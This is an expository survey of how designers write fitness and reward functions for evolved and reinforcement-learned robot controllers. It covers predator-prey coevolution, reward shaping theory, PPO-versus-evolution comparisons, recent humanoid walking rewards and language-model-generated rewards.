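Nolfi ended each training trial as soon as the robot had released one peg, so nothing the robot did afterwards affected its score, including whether it could turn away from the wall and start again. In the final test, however, it had to clear five pegs in one long run. The random starting positions probably helped, because some trials would have begun with an unloaded robot close to a wall, as it would be after a delivery. A designer who always started the robot in the middle of the arena might have bred robots that delivered one peg and then got stuck.

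Designers can also choose when scoring begins, as Macinnes and Di Paolo did with the settling period that kept falling bodies from earning distance.

### Opponents as part of the environment

When a task involves another robot, that robot's behavior determines which skills are useful. Schultz and colleagues (1996) evolved a shepherd robot to drive a second robot, the "sheep", into a goal area. The shepherd earned 100 percent for success, a smaller fixed percentage if the sheep was close to the goal when time ran out, and nothing otherwise. This score left the method of herding open, but the researchers also determined what the shepherd would need to learn by writing a fixed program for the sheep. A sheep that always fled directly from the shepherd would require a different technique from one that followed walls. The best shepherd succeeded in 67 percent of tests on real robots, all against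 the sheep it had trained with.

Nelson and colleagues say that in most predator-and-prey experiments only one side evolves, while the other uses a controller designed by hand. Nolfi and Floreano (1998) let both sides evolve. They kept 100 predators and 100 prey, and based the scores on the time *t* at which the two robots touched:

$$F_{prey} = \frac{t}{t_{max}} \qquad\qquad F_{predator} = 1 - \frac{t}{t_{max}}$$

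If contact comes a quarter of the way through the trial, the prey scores 0.25 and the predator 0.75. The two scores always add up to 1, so one side can gain only what the other loses. In principle, as in Nelson and Grant's games, the designer does not have to choose a series of harder tasks, because the opponents improve.

Both populations became fairly competent within about 25 generations and then went through repeated cycles of better and worse performance. A predator only needs to beat the prey that exist at the time. If the current prey all flee in one way, predators can specialise in catching them and lose the ability to catch an earlier kind, which can then return. This doesn't show in the score, because a predator can earn the same 0.5 against weak prey or excellent prey.

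Nolfi and Floreano reduced the cycling by using a hall of fame, a collection of the best opponents from earlier generations. A predator that can catch only prey from the current generation does badly against this collection. The method works at least to some extent. Even with competition, though, the designer still has to decide which opponents each robot meets and what bodies and sensors the two sides have. Nelson and Grant avoided unequal bodies by having teams from a single population play a symmetrical game.

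### The designer's retries

The formula, arena and trial length in a published experiment are usually the ones that worked. Earlier versions may have failed, and the designer learned from each failure. Nolfi is unusually open about this. Besides the unsuccessful penalty, he reports that he tried higher and lower mutation rates and kept the one that gave the best results overall, and that combining the genomes of two parents brought no improvement. Floreano and Mondada moved the obstacles to a later stage only after the robots had failed with obstacles from the start.

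In effect, the designer runs a second, slower selection process, choosing between whole experiments by watching the robots. Ten versions of the charging experiment, at ten days each, would take more than three months.

Retries can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Suppose a fitness function produces a good robot in only one run out of ten. A designer who tries ten such functions, with one run each, has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success. If the published paper describes only the successful run, readers will probably credit the function for what was mostly luck. Repeating the final experiment, as Nolfi did ten times for each network, guards against this.

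In 2020, Mauro Birattari and colleagues proposed a stricter vocabulary for research on robot swarms, where researchers also use optimization to produce controllers. They call a design process automatic only if it runs without human intervention. If a person steers it, for example by adjusting the algorithm's settings for a particular task, they call it semi-automatic. They complain that published work is often vague about what the human did, but they accept semi-automatic design, which may suit an engineer who has time to supervise it.

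By that standard, much of evolutionary robotics is semi-automatic. It matters when the designer made each decision. Writing a fitness function once, as a statement of the task, is compatible with automatic design, but rewriting it after every disappointing run is not, even if the final version has a single term. A fair test of an automatic method would fix all its settings first and then apply the method to tasks its designers had not used while developing it.

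As early as 1996, Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff questioned whether designing a good fitness function takes less effort than designing the controller by hand. The same year, Floreano and Mondada conceded that even a simple task requires some effort and several attempts at the fitness function, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what an autonomous robot should do.

The best defence is that people can often judge a behavior more easily than they can program it. Floreano and Urzelai, citing Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, say that devising a suitable fitness function is often easier than designing the corresponding program. Nolfi's robot, for example, might face 14,400 sensory situations by his count, given different angles and distances, walls and pegs, and a full or empty gripper. A programmer would need rules that worked in all the situations that mattered, though not a separate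 rule for each. To judge the robot, somebody only has to count the pegs outside the arena.

Some people can judge a robot's behavior without being able to write down a rule for it. Nelson and colleagues describe breeder training, in which a person watches the robot and rewards what looks right, as a dog trainer does with a clicker. They add that the trainer still relies on personal knowledge of how to do the task.

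This defence is convincing for judging, but a designer also has to find out why a run failed and what to change. Nolfi could see that loaded robots were hitting pegs, but he had to understand both the task and the selection process to work out that the robots needed more encounters with pegs rather than a bigger penalty.

Silva, Duarte and colleagues accept this and argue for planning the human contribution openly. For them, the main decision is how to divide the work between human design and evolution. In their method, the designer first tries to find a fitness function for the whole task. If none works, the designer splits the task into parts and tries again, writing a part by hand if it can't be split further or if the simulator can't model it accurately. They used the method for tasks that included finding a way through a double T-shaped maze and cleaning two rooms. It leaves a visible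 record of which parts a person wrote, though it doesn't claim to minimise designer knowledge.

Such records would help answer Matarić and Cliff's question. Nelson and colleagues list the number of generations and the population size for many of the projects they survey, but not how many versions the designers discarded or how many hours they spent on them.

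## From fitness functions to reward functions in deep reinforcement learning

Many legged robots now learn to walk through deep reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts one neural network instead of breeding a population of them. Designers still write a formula, called a reward function, that scores the robot's behavior, usually at every time step. They still rewrite it when the robot finds a useless way to score well.

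### Credit for single steps

The Lausanne experiment also calculated a score at every step, but selection used only the average over the trial. If a robot drove well for 20 seconds and then turned into a wall, its average fell slightly. The procedure did not identify the turn as the mistake, so evolution could only make fewer copies of the whole controller.

Reinforcement learning tries to work out which actions led to which rewards. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that it maximizes as

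$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over many possible trials. The discount factor *γ*, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count less. With *γ* at 0.97, a reward 23 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

The standard algorithm for training robots this way is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Its controller, which the field calls a policy, picks each action partly at random. Training repeats three steps:

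1. The robot acts for a few thousand steps or more, trying slightly different actions in similar situations.
2. The program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had predicted for that situation.
3. It makes the actions that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and keeps each change small.

A good leg movement early in a trial can therefore become more common even if the robot falls over later.

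Discounting can also change which behavior scores highest. Over ten seconds, a one-metre fall and a steady walk at 0.1 metres per second score the same on distance. But with 20 time steps per second and a discount factor of 0.97, a fall in the first second has a discounted return of 0.76 and the walk only 0.17, because most of the walker's progress comes later and is heavily discounted. A designer who moves a plain distance score from evolution to reinforcement learning may make falling more attractive without changing the formula.

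### The standard walking reward

One common test is the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated human figure with 17 motorised joints. It comes with Gymnasium, a collection of practice environments that many researchers use to compare algorithms. With the default weights, the reward at each step is

$$r = 5h + 1.25\,v - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - c$$

- *h* is 1 while the center of the torso is between 1 and 2 metres high. Outside that range, the trial ends.
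- *v* is the forward speed in metres per second.
- ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squared torque commands to the joints.
- *c* is a small penalty for strong contact forces.

A trial lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds. A robot that stands still for the whole trial earns up to 5,000. One that walks at 1 metre per second earns up to 6,250 before penalties, and one that sprints at 3 metres per second but falls after two seconds earns less than 1,200. The survival bonus makes lunging a poor strategy, but it also lets a robot earn four fifths of a walker's reward by standing still.

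Each term has a close relative in evolved walking.

| Term | Closest relative in evolved walking |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | Distance or average speed, as in Chernova and Veloso's AIBO |
| Survival bonus | Ending a trial at a fall, so that the robot covers no more ground |
| Control cost | Gomi and Ide's penalty for overloading the motors |
| Contact cost | Penalties for scraping the belly or bobbing, though these don't measure force |

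The contact cost had a similar purpose to the penalty for downward motion that Boeing and colleagues used to get a smoother gait. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) penalized hard impacts "to encourage smooth rather than hopping gaits". A newer software library from mujocolab contains even closer matches, including a reward term for the mechanical power that the motors use and a tilt term that is zero when the robot is perfectly upright.

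Similar terms don't prove that one field learned from the other. The Farama Foundation traces the Humanoid to work by Tassa, Erez and Todorov on planning movements by optimization, not to evolutionary robotics. Anyone who rewards a simulated body for moving forward soon sees it fall, flail its legs and waste torque, and could independently invent the same terms to prevent this.

The energy trap, in which a penalty on effort favors standing still, also occurs in deep reinforcement learning. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises people who add their own robot to set the control cost to zero at first and raise it as needed.

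### When extra reward leaves the goal unchanged

An added term that was meant only to help the search can change which behavior is best. In reinforcement learning, a designer can rule this out mathematically. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the added reward has the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

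where *s* is the situation before a step, *a* is the action and *s′* is the situation afterwards. Φ, the potential function, is any number that the designer assigns to each situation, such as a higher one for being closer to the goal.

The reason is that the added rewards cancel. Over a trial of *T* steps, they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

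Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting potential is the same for every policy. The last term shrinks towards zero over a long trial if *γ* is below 1, and is the same for every policy if all trials end in the same situation. The extra reward then shifts every policy's total by the same amount.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the danger with a bicycle that has to reach a goal a few moves away. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 from every round trip and can do better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position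 closer to the goal, a move back also loses 3, and the round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything. Randløv and Alstrøm had encountered the problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Any change that does not meet it, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or shifting them, can alter the best policy in some task. The survival bonus does not meet the condition when *γ* is 1, because a robot that stays in the same position gains no potential but keeps collecting the bonus.

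The theorem is much less useful for evolution. If every trial ends in the same situation and *γ* is 1, the added reward gives every controller the same extra total, so it doesn't help selection. Reinforcement learning can still benefit, because the reward arrives at different steps. If trials stop at a time limit, wherever the robot is, the final potentials differ. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the added reward gives partial credit for finishing close to it, much like the distance term that Keymeulen and colleagues used. This can guide selection, but it can also change which robot scores highest.

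A designer also needs to know something about the solution to choose a good potential. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if Φ equals the total reward that the best policy would earn from each situation, but a designer who knew those totals would have little need for training. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid on which its moves went in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time. They estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8. Nobody has such a simple estimate for a robot halfway through a stride. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a running humanoid, most successes in robotics have used added rewards without the guarantee that a potential provides.

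### Evolving robots with a reward made for PPO

In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) tested what happens when a reward function from one kind of algorithm is used with the other. Stefano Nolfi had evolved the peg-clearing robots two decades earlier, so at least one person connects the two fields.

They compared PPO with OpenAI-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many slightly altered copies of a controller and then shifts the controller towards the changes that scored well. The test robots were five simulated bodies from PyBullet, a free physics simulator. PyBullet's reward functions, which their designers had made for reinforcement learning, added up six components:

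- speed towards a target
- a bonus for staying upright, worth 2 per step for the humanoid and 1 for the others
- a cost for electricity
- a cost for large motor commands, called the stall cost
- a cost for each joint at its limit
- a penalty of 1 for falling

With these functions, evolution produced higher rewards than PPO on every robot except the humanoid, but the evolved robots hardly travelled. In most runs, the four non-humanoid robots settled into a posture they could hold, and the humanoid moved on the spot to delay its fall. The robots trained with PPO walked much farther towards the target.

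Standing still could earn more than an early attempt at walking. A motionless robot collects about 1,000 points in a full trial of 1,000 steps. A robot that is learning to walk might earn 0.5 points per step for speed but fall after 300 steps, for a total of less than 450. If only speed were rewarded, the learner would score 150 and the motionless robot zero.

Pagliuca and colleagues then searched for functions that suited evolution, adding terms only when a robot failed without them. The last column of the table gives the average total for the best evolved controllers, almost certainly calculated with the new functions. The totals cannot be compared between robots because the formulas differ.

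| Robot | New reward function | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Speed | 2,293 |
| Two-legged walker | Speed | 1,232 |
| Half-cheetah | Speed, minus 0.1 for each joint at its limit | 2,571 |
| Ant | The same, plus a bonus of 0.01 and a stall cost weighted at 0.01 | 1,422 |
| Humanoid | The ant's terms with a bonus of 0.75, plus penalties for pushing joints past their limits and for facing away from the target | 1,867 |

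Speed alone was enough for the hopper and the walker, whose bodies could not tip sideways. The humanoid needed the most help. It had learned to push its joints past their limits for several steps and then reverse the motors, so that their torque combined with the force the simulator used to push the joints back. This launched it towards the target in a physically impossible jump, and then it fell over.

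When Pagliuca and colleagues trained PPO with the new functions, it did much worse than with the old ones on every robot except the humanoid. The hopper and walker never started to improve. The half-cheetah and ant improved at first and then got worse. The humanoid may have been an exception because its new function still had a substantial bonus for staying upright, which they found PPO needed.

Their explanation is that PPO explores by randomizing its actions, while evolution mainly varies the controllers. A robot with random actions struggles to hold a pose, so it has to learn not to fall before it can learn to walk, and a bonus for staying up helps it start. The randomness also makes the robot unlikely to settle into standing still. An evolved controller with almost no randomness can stand still easily, and the same bonus rewards it for doing so.

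This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. One test would be to evolve controllers with much noisier actions under the old functions and check whether the robots still fail to move. The researchers also adjusted the new functions based on what evolved, and did not tune PPO's settings to match. Still, the failures were large and affected most of the robots, so comparing two algorithms on one reward function can be badly misleading.

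A poor result may come from the population size rather than the reward function. The evolved humanoid averaged less than 200 points with populations of 40, 100 or 200, but 1,867 with a population of 500 and the same total amount of simulation. A designer who had tried only the smaller populations might have kept rewriting a reward function that already worked.

### Three scores for one robot

*Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova, 2026) brings a reward function from reinforcement learning into evolutionary robotics. It adapts the reward for Gymnasium's Ant, a four-legged body with eight motors, to a similar robot from evolutionary robotics. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (Mertan and Cheney, 2024) also evolves soft robots on a shared benchmark, while tracing its work back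 to Sims. Its score subtracts 0.01 at every time step until the robot finishes the course. Because evolution uses only the total score, the penalty measures how long the robot takes.

Godin-Dubois and colleagues used a simulated "spider" robot with eight hinges and sensors that reported only the hinge positions. They tried two kinds of controller: a set of linked oscillators with 8 to 36 adjustable numbers, which produces rhythmic movement at almost any setting, and an ordinary neural network with from 72 to many thousands of adjustable numbers. They evolved both kinds with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which changes tend to work well together, and also trained the networks with PPO. They did ten runs per condition. Each evolutionary run consisted of 10,000 ten-second trials, or two million time steps in total, and each PPO run used the same number of steps.

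The first score was speed in a set direction. The second, adapted from the Ant, was

$$R_g = v - 0.5\,\lVert S \rVert - 0.0005\,\lVert F \rVert$$

where *v* is forward speed, *S* contains the eight control signals and *F* the contact forces. The third rewarded walking at 50 centimetres per second with little sideways or vertical motion and the body 20 centimetres up. The table shows the results for the best design of each kind. Each row has its own scale.

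| Score | Oscillators, evolved | Networks, evolved | Networks, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Speed minus control and contact costs | 117.34 | 80.78 | −0.23 |
| Target speed and posture | 11.22 | 12.69 | 11.19 |

Under the second score, PPO's networks did about as well as a robot that never moved. Among the evolved networks, only the simplest, with no hidden layer, scored well. Godin-Dubois and colleagues had expected this reward to suit networks and reinforcement learning, since its designers made it for them. They attribute the failure to the penalty on large movements, which makes early learning harder. The oscillators suffered less because their design makes them move rhythmically almost unavoidably, a tendency that the reward failed to encourage.

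They also scored the finished controllers on functions not used to train them, and the results support this explanation. Networks that PPO had trained for speed alone reached 97.69 on the second score, far above the −0.23 of networks trained on that score directly. (The caption names the training and testing scores in the opposite order, but the sizes of the numbers fit only this reading.) So the networks could produce gaits that scored well despite the penalty, but training with the penalty kept PPO from finding them.

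The exact form of the penalty may have made matters worse. The original Ant reward squares the control signals, according to the Farama Foundation, but the published formula for the spider doesn't. Squaring makes the penalty smaller for weak signals and larger for strong ones, which helps a robot that is just starting to learn to walk. If all eight signals have a strength of 0.1, the original penalty is 0.04 and the spider's is 0.14, so the spider has to move more than three times as fast to offset it. At full strength, the original penalty is 4 and the spider's is 1.4.

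The spider's formula also omits the Ant's survival bonus. This probably mattered little, because every trial lasted ten seconds and a constant bonus would have gone to all the robots equally. The smaller training budget is a stronger reason for caution, because Pagliuca and colleagues gave their algorithms 25 times as many steps, and PPO might have escaped the trap with more training.

### Simple rewards on difficult ground

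*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, is the best-known case for simple rewards. It argues that complex movement can come from a simple reward if the environment is varied enough. DeepMind trained a planar two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid on simulated courses with hurdles, gaps, walls, ramps and low platforms. A program generated a new course for every trial.

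Each reward was mainly for forward speed, and the researchers kept a body's reward the same on every course. The two-legged walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, though its reward had no term for either. Because the reward stayed the same, the courses must account for whether the walker jumped or crouched.

The rewards were less bare than this may suggest. The walker's was

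$$r = 10v + 0.5n - |h-1.2| - 10\,I[h<0.3] - 0.1\lVert u \rVert^2$$

where *n* is higher the more upright the torso is, *h* is the torso's height above the feet, *I* is 1 when that height is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and *u* contains the motor commands. Two of the terms describe a standing posture. But speed has so much weight that posture can give way. Crouching to a height of 0.8 costs 0.4 per step, and the walker earns that back by going 0.04 metres per second faster.

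The terrain created several incentives that another designer might have written into the formula. With a hurdle in the way, for example, a robot has to jump to keep earning reward for speed. The researchers also chose the range of obstacle sizes and gave the controllers a map of the ground ahead. The walker's map covered 50 points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres in front. The walker could not have learned to prepare for a gap without that information, even with a perfect reward.

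Heess and colleagues note that a robot has to clear some obstacles by chance before it can learn, which is the bootstrap problem. They found that a walker improved faster when trained on courses where the hurdles got gradually higher than on courses that mixed low and high hurdles. This is environmental staging within a single trial. A robot reaches the high hurdles only after clearing the low ones, so nobody has to decide when the population is ready to move on. However, they show only one representative controller for each kind of course, so the comparison provides little evidence of how reliable the advantage is.

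The humanoid was harder to train. Its results varied widely between runs and depended on the reward, the starting weights and the rule for ending a trial. The researchers tried two rules, one based on the distance between the head and the feet and the other on the head's height above the ground. Some of the gaits worked but looked odd. Heess and colleagues don't claim that varied terrain is enough by itself. They credit earlier work on curricula in machine learning, and none of the 31 works they cite comes from evolutionary robotics.

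### What designers reward in 2025 and 2026

Recent rewards for real robots are usually highest when the robot matches a commanded speed, not when it moves as fast as possible. A person or a higher-level program can then steer the robot by changing the command. The rest of the formula varies greatly in length.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report that reward functions for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, which makes them difficult to tune. They used fewer than ten. Their function rewarded robots for following the commanded speed and turning rate, not falling, and lifting the swinging foot to a suitable height. It penalised extreme joint positions, crossed or splayed feet, a leaning torso and jerky commands. Using a single graphics card, they trained two different humanoids to walk over rough simulated ground in 15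 minutes.

Most of these terms still describe how to walk, and the researchers added more guidance outside the formula. They ended a trial if anything but a foot touched the ground, encouraged symmetrical steps, pushed the robots at random and varied their mass and friction. One command in five was to stand still, so that the robots would not learn to keep stepping on the spot. The penalties started small and grew as the robots stayed up longer, a practical way to avoid the energy trap. Nearly the same reward worked with three algorithms, including PPO. This doesn't contradict Pagliuca and colleagues, since all three are reinforcement learning methods that add randomness to the robot's actions during training.

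At the other extreme, *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses 23 terms to train robots of many shapes: two for following commands, two for staying alive and 19 penalties. The penalties again grow during training. The formula also replaces a negative total with zero before adding the last survival bonus. Without a limit like this, a clumsy robot might lose points at every step, and if a fall ended the trial, it would score best by falling over immediately.

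Some designers specify the gait itself. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) rewards a regular stepping rhythm and joint movements that follow a predesigned trajectory, to speed up learning. *FORGE* (2026) has one group of rewards for when each foot should touch the ground and another for the shape of the gait. In the classification by Nelson and colleagues, such terms would be behavioral, and the prescribed joint trajectory comes close to training data.

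Designers add other terms to correct unwanted behavior. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) starts with Gymnasium's standard reward for a one-legged hopper and adds a term to stop it moving with its knee bent backwards. For two legs, it adds two more terms. A reader can still see in the formula which behaviors the designers wanted to prevent.

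### Rewards written by language models

Repeatedly adjusting a reward and retraining the robot takes a lot of human time, so researchers have tried to automate the loop. These attempts began before today's language models. Bai and colleagues describe work by Elfwing and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to evolve the weights of a potential-based reward for agents that learned to capture food.

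Language models can change the whole formula, because they write it as program code. The best-known system, Eureka, used GPT-4 to propose reward functions, trained a controller with each one, and used the results to guide the next proposals. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka designed rewards at the level of human experts in 83 percent of 29 simulated environments. A successor, DrEureka, also automated the random variation that helps controllers transfer from simulation to real robots, one of the places where designers had supplied knowledge outside the formula.

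*EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to evolve rewards for robot navigation, not walking. People still give the model a description of the task, the available measurements and actions, the constraints, and a simple working reward from an earlier project. The model writes variations on that reward. After each round of training in the later stages, it receives several measures of how the robots performed and revises the code to correct particular weaknesses. People also chose those measures, and a weakness that none of them records will go uncorrected. The loop borrows from evolution, but *EvoNav* names as its precedents recent systems in which language models reflect on earlier attempts, not experiments in evolutionary robotics.

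In *RoboMoRe* (2025), a language model designs both the robot's body and its reward. The model is told to produce rewards that are "quite different from all previous reward functions", an instruction that resembles novelty search. The system scores each combination by how far the robot walks. In tests of an ant-like robot, this distance ranged from 5 to 109 across four cases, and long legs were clearly more efficient only with a suitable reward.

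*RoboMoRe* therefore has two scores. The reward trains the robot step by step, and a person no longer has to write it. The walking distance, a measure written by a person, decides which rewards and bodies survive, so it is a fitness function in the old sense and has the same weaknesses. If falling covered more ground than walking, this score would push the language model towards proposing tall bodies that topple, like those that Sims evolved.

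The automated loop also needs a full training run to test each candidate reward. Seo and colleagues needed 15 minutes to train a humanoid, and at that rate a hundred candidates would take 25 hours on one graphics card. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* replaces reward-based training with a language model that rewrites the controller's code after each trial, but its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.
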